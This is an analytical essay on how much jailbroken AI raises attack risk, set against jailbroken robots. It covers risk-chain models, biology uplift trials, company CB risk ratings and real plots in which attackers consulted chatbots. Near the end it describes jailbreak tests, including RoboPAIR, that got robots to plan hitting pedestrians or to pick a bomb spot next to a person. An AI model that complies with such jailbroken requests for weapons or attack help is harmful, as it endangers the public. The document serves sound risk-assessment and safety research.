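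These cases show that a small robot can kill, and with fire or explosives it can kill several people at once. But the victims still have to be near the robot or whatever it sets off. A contagious disease can reach people who were nowhere near its release, because each infected person can infect others. The harm from a biological weapon can therefore grow in two stages, first as people copy the information and then as the disease spreads.

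### Why a million copies need not mean a million attackers

To carry out an attack, someone who has read weapons instructions still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and the will to kill large numbers of people. Few readers have all of these, so a million people could read the same instructions without any attack following. In the cost formula above, *c* is close to zero only if it covers just reading. If it also includes the work of building and using a weapon, it may be far higher than the price of a robot dog.

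A commenter on the 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* makes a version of this objection. The commenter recalls a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier invited ideas for terrorist attacks that would do a lot of damage with few resources. The commenter argues that many of those ideas would work without a biological weapon, yet real terrorists do not try to maximise damage in that way. If very few people want to do as much damage as possible, giving more people the means may change little.

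The essay's author agrees that potential bioterrorists are rare, but replies that there could still be a few slightly competent attempts, enough to support the low probabilities the essay relies on. The number of readers could therefore matter. If each reader independently has a probability *q* of carrying out a successful attack, the chance of at least one among *n* readers is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* were 1 in 10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would be 0.01 percent with a thousand readers and nearly 10 percent with a million.

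That calculation is weakest in its assumption that *q* stays the same as the audience grows. The people who search hardest for weapons information are probably the most motivated, and they may find it while it is still hard to get. In that case, wider circulation mostly adds people who are curious or find it by accident. Ten times as many readers would probably mean much less than ten times the risk, but would still raise the chance of reaching someone with the skill and intention who lacks a particular piece of knowledge.

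The essay also estimates that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 more deaths a year, in expectation, than if such models existed only behind good safeguards. The estimate is based on COVID-19, which the author says killed around 30 million people, and on a guess that the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. The author still suspects that the benefits of releasing such models, mainly for safety research and public awareness, outweigh this harm.

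An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the higher figure requires either a larger increase or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. The author acknowledges that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on how many people would make a reasonably competent attempt. That number could grow, since a few widely reported attacks might inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings. People who had never considered a biological weapon would then be looking for information already in circulation.

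## The steps between a jailbroken output and an injury

The chance *q* that someone who reads weapons instructions carries out a successful attack depends on every step between reading them and killing people. Looking at the steps separately helps explain why *q* is so small, and why the matching chance for a robot may be much larger. The table starts after the jailbreak has worked, when the attacker already has an answer from the chatbot or a robot whose model has accepted a harmful command.

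| Weapons information: what must happen next | Who can interrupt it | Robot: what must happen next | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker understands the answer correctly | The AI company, by closing the account before the follow-up questions | The model writes a plan that this machine can execute | The manufacturer, which decides what the model can make the robot do |
| The attacker obtains materials and equipment | Suppliers, including DNA synthesis companies that screen orders | The robot's controller runs the plan and no safety stop halts it | The manufacturer and the engineers who installed the robot |
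| The attacker does the skilled work | Colleagues, laboratory managers and police | The robot reaches a person and injures them | Whoever runs the site, by keeping people away; the person or a bystander, by reacting in time |
| The work produces a weapon that functions | Police, if they learn of the project | | |
| The attacker delivers it to the target | Police and security staff | | |
| The weapon causes casualties | Doctors and public health agencies | | |

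The attacker can give up at any of the six weapons steps, and other people have time to notice a project that takes weeks or months. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends layering safeguards across several steps, which also helps against attackers who never used AI.

A jailbroken robot may injure someone before anyone has time to call the police, so most of the victim's protection must already be in place, such as a speed limit in the controller or a fence around the machine. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, explain why such protection is hard to get right. Safety depends on the order of the robot's movements as well as its surroundings, and a controller that checks movements one at a time can miss a dangerous sequence of individually safe ones. Ma and colleagues also find that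 small errors in perception grow as the robot acts on them. These errors may hurt a bystander or spoil the attacker's plan.

### How the probabilities multiply

Suppose that each of the six weapons steps has a 0.3 chance of success and each of the three robot steps has a 0.7 chance. With these invented figures, the weapons chain has a 0.3⁶ chance of success, or about 0.0007, and the robot chain has a 0.7³ chance, or about 0.34. The robot jailbreak would be about 470 times as likely to end in an injury. The number of steps accounts for only part of that gap, since six steps with a 0.7 chance each would still have about a 0.12 chance of all succeeding.

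The result depends on how an analyst divides the chain. If skilled work and a functioning weapon are really one step, the weapons chain has five steps and succeeds more than three times as often. An analyst can make almost any outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability.

Multiplying the chances of passing each step is correct only if each figure is the chance for attackers who have passed all the earlier steps. Those chances are usually higher than the chances for attackers overall, because the people who get through a hard step tend to be skilled and persistent. Suppose a quarter of attackers are experts who pass every step with probability 0.9, and the rest are novices who pass with probability 0.1. The average chance of passing any one step is 0.3, so treating six steps as independent gives about a 0.0007 chance of completing them all.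 The actual chance for a randomly chosen attacker is about 0.13, roughly 180 times as high, and nearly all who succeed are experts.

Attackers can also retry failed steps. Three tries at each step raise a 0.3 chance of success to about 0.66, and the whole chain then succeeds about 8 percent of the time. Some steps are hard to repeat, though. A failed delivery, for example, may end in arrest. Other links between steps make success less likely. A mistake in the chatbot's answer can make every later step fail, and *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) notes that a more dangerous pathogen may be harder to acquire and may provoke a stronger public health response.

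AI increases the risk most when it helps with several steps. If a chatbot doubles the chance of success at one step from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of completing the chain also doubles, to about 0.0015. If it does the same at all six steps, the chance rises 64-fold, to nearly 0.05. A model that only explains a method is therefore much less useful to an attacker than one that can also help find suppliers and work out why an experiment failed.

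Help with failures may also keep people from giving up. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues that each doubling of the effort a plot requires makes about half of the would-be attackers drop out. By that rule, an AI system that cut the effort to a quarter would leave four times as many people still trying. Klempner, who works for a company that tests AI models for safety, offers no data for the rule, so the exact rate is doubtful. But the general effect is plausible, and it would raise the probability of completing each step at which an attacker might otherwise give up.

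### The risk chain model in biology

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, applied this kind of reasoning to biological attacks before chatbots were a concern. In their model, an actor's chance of passing each step is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply as power increases and levels off near one. Power follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson treat the steps as independent and ask who would most likely be responsible if an attack occurred.

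They find that the attacker would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. With fewer steps, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. As an invented example, suppose a million weak actors and a hundred strong ones all try, and that the weak pass each step with probability 0.1 and the strong with probability 0.9. With six steps, the weak group produces an average of one successful attack and the strong group 53. With three steps, the averages are 1,000 for the weak group and 73 for the strong. If AI removed steps from the chain, it could change who the likely attacker is as well as how likely an attack is.

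Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps are unequal, the hardest one mainly determines how far an actor gets. A step that already succeeds nine times in ten can improve only slightly, while one that succeeds once in a hundred could improve a hundredfold. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* divides a biological attack into six steps: forming the intention, choosing a method, obtaining biological data, making the pathogen, testing it and releasing it. Its illustrative ratings for the chance of success are high for the first three steps, low for making and testing, and medium for release. By these ratings, a chatbot that only helps someone find information helps with steps that were already likely to succeed.

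Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out whether a new pathogen will spread among people is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. A pathogen that survives in the laboratory may still fail to spread, and nobody can calculate its spread from its design. Montague concludes that poorly resourced attackers cannot produce a new agent capable of a global catastrophe. AI would not help much, because the missing data has to come from the real world.

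Those multiples come from an argument rather than measurements, and they apply to new pathogens. A known pathogen's ability to spread is already established. Montague replies that defenders would also know the pathogen and might have vaccines and treatments ready. These could reduce the death toll considerably but still leave it large, so the argument is more convincing against the most extreme scenarios than against an epidemic that kills a million people.

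*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quantifies such a chain for individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Its model combines six estimates: how many people have a given level of training, what share could make a virus, how many would get past the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

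Righetti then supposes that AI systems can coach people well in both laboratory work and attack planning, and that no new safeguards are added. Among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, the share able to make a virus rises from about 1 percent to about 11 percent, and the share of those who would try doubles. Together, these multiply attempts from this group by about 22. Biology PhDs gain much less, because many of them could already do the work. Overall, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker rises from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

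Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Their broad agreement is reassuring about the reasoning but not about the precision, since Righetti's 90 percent range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. The extra 12,000 deaths a year are far fewer than the 100,000 guessed in the 2025 essay on open-weight models, although the two estimates cover different scenarios. In Righetti's main scenario, all of the added harm comes from AI making an epidemic more likely, while the deaths per epidemic stay at about 2.5 million.

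### Attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot

Testers have little trouble getting past the first step for conventional weapons. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism had sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, and that 32 percent of the requests produced usable information. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, November 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained such help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Neither test involved the later steps, so real attacks are better evidence of how much the answers help an attacker.

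The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), in *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. These plots didn't necessarily involve jailbreaks, since a chatbot will answer many questions useful to a plotter without one.

The best-known case is the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025. Police said the attacker, an Army Green Beret named Matthew Livelsberger, had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Fortune, 2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 886* describes this information as publicly available. The truck held about 27 kg of pyrotechnic material, and MPR News (2025) reported that officials were still unsure what had set it off. It may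 have been the flash from the gun Livelsberger used to kill himself. The Express Tribune's *Generative AI Linked to Vegas Hotel Blast* reported that seven other people suffered minor injuries. Livelsberger was a trained soldier, and ChatGPT probably told him little that he could not have found with a search engine.

A car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi did far more harm on November 10, 2025, killing the bomber and 11 other people and injuring 29 (The Week, *NIA chargesheet reveals Umar un Nabi revived dormant AGuH module*, 2026). McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found the group behind the attack had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT beforehand. India's National Investigation Agency makes a similar allegation in its charges but says the group also used YouTube (Deccan Chronicle, *NIA*). The charges also say the group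 tested rocket-borne explosives in a forest (India TV, 2026), so it may have used ChatGPT's help for those instead of the car bomb.

Other attackers used chatbots more for planning than for weapons. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS also reports that the family of a child critically wounded in the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology groups these cases with the May 2025 bombing of a Palm Springs clinic and a knife attack in Tira, Israel. In August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, before any attack took place. They allege that the suspect may have used AI to plan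 it.

The clearest reports of help at several steps come from Nigeria. For a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the armed group Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that factions had teams of five to 20 people asking AI models about bombs, drones, tactics and logistics. A former commander called the models' restrictions manageable. Juelich concludes that the improvements reinforced one another and together allowed coordinated drone attacks on several sites, which no single improvement would have made possible. This is an example of the multiplication effect, but the evidence comes from former fighters' memories, mostly of 2024, and the group was already killing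 thousands of people before it had chatbots.

The same study has an example of how much can go wrong when people act on an AI's answer. One faction used AI to work out how to jump trenches on motorcycles. The Decoder reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

All these attackers used conventional weapons. Juelich heard that Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons, but found that its use of AI remained conventional. Even the Red Fort bombing, which killed or injured 40 people besides the bomber, falls short of California's cutoff of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The cases show that violent people consult chatbots and sometimes go on to kill. They are much weaker evidence that the attacks depended on a chatbot's help, because as more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more attackers will have used one whether or not it helped.

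### Whether a shorter chain means a greater risk

The record of deliberate injuries by jailbroken robots is harder to establish. Ma and colleagues cite fatal crashes after driving software misclassified pedestrians, and near-injuries from robot arms that misinterpreted instructions such as "move quickly". These accidents confirm that a machine's bad decision can quickly hurt someone, but they do not show whether an attacker has ever caused an injury with a jailbreak. Even a record with no such injuries would mean little if hardly anyone had tried. If each attempt had the invented 0.34 chance of success, there would still be about a 28 percent chance that nobody got hurt in three attempts.

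A short chain makes injury more likely, but it does not make the injury larger. Under the invented figures, a robot jailbreak that injures one person per success causes 0.34 expected injuries per attempt. The weapons chain causes more expected harm per attempt if a successful attack harms more than about 470 people. An epidemic could harm millions, so the weapons jailbreak would be the greater danger per attempt despite its much lower odds of success. The robot jailbreak could still be the greater danger if the chance of completing the weapons chain were thousands of times lower than 0.0007, or if robot attacks were vastly more common.

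The number of steps can also change. OpenAI's highest weapons tier covers models that can produce a biological threat without human help. Such a model would remove much of the skilled work and many of the points where a person might give up, but the disease could still spread just as far.

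## Judging the evidence on weapons information

Skilled laboratory work is the step where a chatbot's help is hardest to judge, because a clear written answer does not necessarily make a beginner better at it. Researchers measure this help with uplift trials, which compare how well people do the same task with an AI model or with only the internet. The laboratory tasks are harmless stand-ins for weapons work, so even a perfect trial would measure a related skill rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

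Few trials have been published. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), of seven AI companies, only Anthropic had published one by July 2025. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the test ended with the written plan.

### The largest laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day, without a teacher,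 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what a completely successful jailbreak would add.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the models by how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent).

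The model group had a higher success rate than the internet group in four of the five separate tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller stages, the model group had the higher completion rate in 21 of them.

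### Why the trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out

The main result rests on nine successes. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have come out ahead.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent with the internet and 40.4 percent with models. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial could easily miss a real effect. They calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise in the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. The result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit and better evidence against a large one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

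Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from making a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed, perhaps because wrong answers waste time, to making success more than two and a half times as likely. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5 percent. This is some evidence of uplift, but Hong and colleagues devised the analysis after the trial, which makes it less reliable than a test they had committed to beforehand. For completing all three core tasks, the same method gives a multiplier of 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

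The trial may also have understated what the models could do. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an account by one of the trial's authors, notes that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI. For example, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so it is unclear how much extra practice would have helped.

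In other ways the trial was easier than an attack. Participants had an equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and could do the tasks separately instead of carrying one product from start to finish. These advantages probably raised the success rates of both groups, but we cannot tell from the trial whether AI would make more or less difference to someone who lacked them.

The low success rates surprised forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the predictions of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted success rates of 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the model group. Both forecasts were too high, especially the one for the model group. According to METR, several people then lowered their estimates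 of the risk somewhat. The error is also a reason to be cautious about Righetti's model of epidemic risk, because the reviewers who broadly agreed with it had expertise similar to the forecasters'.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory gives weak evidence in the other direction. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten employees with no laboratory experience who attempted a routine three-day task using bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the ChatGPT group's total was four. The paper gives the internet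 group's total as three, although its description of the attempts adds up to two.

Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful than the comparison. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could speak and interpret video kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

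### Larger gains on a computer

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, for up to 13 hours on the longest. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87.

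That figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in ordinary accuracy. The share of correct answers was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The effect is large and statistically solid, but people with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong. They beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

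The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices using models scored 25 percent. The novices evidently failed to ask for the right help or rejected correct answers, so their results may understate what a more experienced user could achieve.

AI gave no advantage on a long virology problem, where the internet group scored 58 percent and the model group 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, much of the models' help on the other problems may have been in finding the right source, which is the kind of help Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard describes. The result on this problem is less reliable than the others, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

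A trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that writing a complete plan is harder than answering separate questions. In November 2026, before releasing its open-weight model Beam, the company compared it with Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus, using only their assigned model. A specialist then scored the plans.

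The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been 1.1.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The many scores of zero support the modest claim that most untrained people cannot produce a usable plan in an afternoon with these models. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it cannot measure uplift over using the internet alone. The median of zero may also be the wrong measure, because a catastrophic attack requires only one capable person. With ten people in each group, there is no way to tell whether the score of 56 came mainly from Kimi K3 or from an unusually able participant.

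### Where the laboratory novices went wrong

A reanalysis of the Active Site trial suggests that novices' lack of practical skill only partly explains the gap between on-screen and laboratory results. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and the policy institute RAND compared the participants' conversations with the models with the laboratory notebooks.

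They concentrated on the DNA task, whose first step can be done entirely on a computer. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable method for joining them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 finished the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

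But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted using what each person did in their last attempt.

| Model-assisted participants | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

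Of the 60 people who started, 31 had an approach that could not have worked however skilled they were. Of the 29 with a workable approach, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. By the original count, the success rate would have been 12 out of 56, or 21 percent.

The 41 percent is an upper estimate of how often novices succeed at the hands-on part. Some of the 31 people with an unworkable approach would probably have failed at the bench even with a correct one. The 31 may also have been less careful or less able than the 29 who got the plan right. The new count also uses only the last attempt, so it could miss someone who tried a correct approach early, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong one. However, anyone who found the right approach late had little time to carry it out, and might have succeeded with a few more weeks.

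The estimate gives a rough limit on how much correct advice could have helped. If all 60 participants had started with a workable approach and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Correct advice would then have at most doubled the success rate, and participants would still have had to produce the virus.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The older models were also worse at handling badly worded questions, a serious weakness when the user is a novice. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, but testing a newer model's advice is another on-screen test, and strong on-screen results had already led people to expect too much from the 2025 trial.

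Models still give wrong advice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes exercises in which experts tried to use the model for weapons planning. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures the model had guessed. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

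### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Many regard it as the main protection against a novice with a chatbot. Romero-Severson and colleagues, for instance, write that the main barrier for an untrained person is often a lack of skill rather than a lack of knowledge.

The Active Site trial gives this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than text. Novices may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Between weeks two and eight, participants who had AI models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

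*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the need for tacit knowledge is a weaker protection than it looks, because the term covers skills of very different difficulty. The paper estimates how long a beginner needs for each skill, based on the SecureBio team's own laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
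| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. As evidence that people can acquire these skills, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They add that many procedures can succeed despite a fair number of mistakes.

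Most students on degree courses have teachers, however, and an attacker might not. The internet group in the Active Site trial is a better test, because its members had neither teachers nor AI. Both sides can cite its results. More than half of these novices learned to grow cells within eight weeks, even though people often say that task requires a mentor. But only 6.6 percent completed all three core tasks.

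The reanalysis narrows the disagreement. Better advice could have corrected the plans of the 31 people with an unworkable approach, so their failure does not show that practical skill was the barrier. The failure of the 17 who had a workable approach is more consistent with a lack of practical skill, though some may have run out of time.

The remaining disagreement is about which skills an attack requires. If following a documented procedure is enough, inexperience delays an attacker by weeks or months. If the attacker must work out why an undocumented failure keeps happening, inexperience could delay them by years, unless a model can diagnose the failure. Outsiders can't easily check whether a documented procedure is enough, because publishing a detailed case that it is would itself be an information hazard.

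### Whether experts gain more than novices

Trials of novices may be testing the wrong people. Sandberg and Nelson's model suggested that a successful attacker would probably be a powerful actor. Experts can also do more than novices with an imperfect assistant, because they can spot a wrong quantity, ask a precise question and carry out the corrected plan. They are also the most likely to attempt a new weapon, which could do more harm than a known one.

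State weapons programmes are the extreme case. US intelligence agencies said in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological programmes. Anthropic cited the assessment when explaining its biology restrictions, and argues that access to frontier models could speed up those programmes.

There are many more novices than experts, and Righetti estimated that people with less training gain more from AI. Both are reasons to concentrate on novices, but a smaller relative gain can still add more risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises an expert's chance of success from 10 to 15 percent and a novice's from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. The novice's chance rises tenfold and the expert's by only half, but the added risk from one expert's attempt equals that from about 56 novices' attempts. Which group matters more therefore depends on how many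 of each would try, which uplift trials cannot measure.

The evidence on experts comes from planning exercises. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. None of the specialists gave it a 4. Young scientists on Anthropic's staff also tried to use the model to design a new or enhanced agent, but reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

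Another exercise tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Only two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Every team had the model, so the exercise provides no other evidence of what people could have done without it.

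Anthropic ran two uplift trials of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, comparing work done with and without AI. One trial used a virology protocol and the other a catastrophic scenario. On a scale from 0 to 1, a secondary account gives average scores of 0.64 for PhD-level biologists with the model and 0.37 for those with only the internet, and adds that even the best plans were not fully viable. If those figures are right, experts with the model scored about 1.7 times as high on their written work. The scores do not show how much the model would have helped them in a laboratory.

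Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define when the research is new, and that the work needs stricter oversight because the results could help an attacker. Experts also vary widely in ability, which makes a fair comparison difficult. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* suggests that randomly assigning about 100 experts would probably solve that problem, if that many could be found.

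### Company ratings and a current estimate

Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

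The CB-1 rating is a precaution. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that the model passes the threshold. The company said it first adopted stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. Participants in Active Site's trial had access to Opus 4, and the trial found no significant uplift. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, so it did not show that the precaution was unnecessary.

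The CB-2 judgement is more contentious. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, had already objected that Anthropic had made the threshold harder to reach. The threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help such attackers, and it is now whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. Mythos 5 would seem to have met the older threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* also notes how heavily the judgement on Mythos 5.1 depends on exercises with human experts. The three chemists' widely differing scores show how much such a result can depend on who is on the panel.

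Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. Beam scored 61 percent on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, on which a score of 31 percent is better than the median expert's. The rating's baseline moves as other open-weight models change, so a "Limited" rating should not count as evidence that open-weight models as a group are safe.

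Righetti's epidemic model starts from 2,000 expected deaths a year. If AI changes only the attackers' chance of making a virus, and does so by the same factor that Hong and colleagues estimated for the three core tasks in the trial, a rough calculation gives about 2,600 expected deaths a year, with a range from 1,400 to 4,700. Righetti's higher figure of 14,000 depends on effective AI coaching, and the trial produced no evidence that mid-2025 models could provide it.

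This calculation applies a result from novices to every attacker, and it depends on Righetti's uncertain figure of 2,000. It also describes models more than a year old. Since then, models have stopped making some of the errors that held participants back, and the expert exercises suggest that models give real help with planning, so the range for the models of late 2026 should extend further above 2,600 than below it. A new trial would reduce this uncertainty. METR proposes running one about every six months, and notes that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs that would not rise much if participants tested an additional model.

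## Judging the robot demonstrations: simulation and hardware

Tests of robot jailbreaks report much higher success rates than the laboratory trials of weapons information, sometimes 100 percent. But researchers have counted everything from a paragraph of text to a knife going into a doll as a success, so the rates mean little until we know what physically happened. The levels below run from the weakest to the strongest evidence that a jailbroken robot can hurt somebody:

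1. A harmful text plan. A model writes a plan or approves a command, and no robot moves.
2. A simulated action. A robot in a computer simulation carries out the command.
3. Real movement with a stand-in for the harm. A real robot moves, but the dangerous part is imaginary, such as a bomb that isn't there.
4. Damage to an object or a dummy. The robot hits, cuts or soaks something. A fake knife still counts if the robot makes the contact that would do the damage.
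5. Injury to a person.

### The first robot jailbreaks

In 2024 Robey and colleagues tested their automated jailbreak method, RoboPAIR, on three systems, trying seven harmful tasks five times each. All 35 trials succeeded on every system. Direct requests for the same tasks had succeeded in only five, one and three of 35 trials on the three systems, so the jailbreak greatly increased how often the models complied.

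The criterion for success depended on the system. The researchers showed Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia, short clips from a public collection of driving videos and asked it for plans such as hitting pedestrians on a crossing. Dolphins wrote the plans, but it was not driving a car. The second system was a Jackal, a small wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner. In the bomb task, which involved no actual bomb, it named a spot next to a person in the laboratory as the best place for an explosion.

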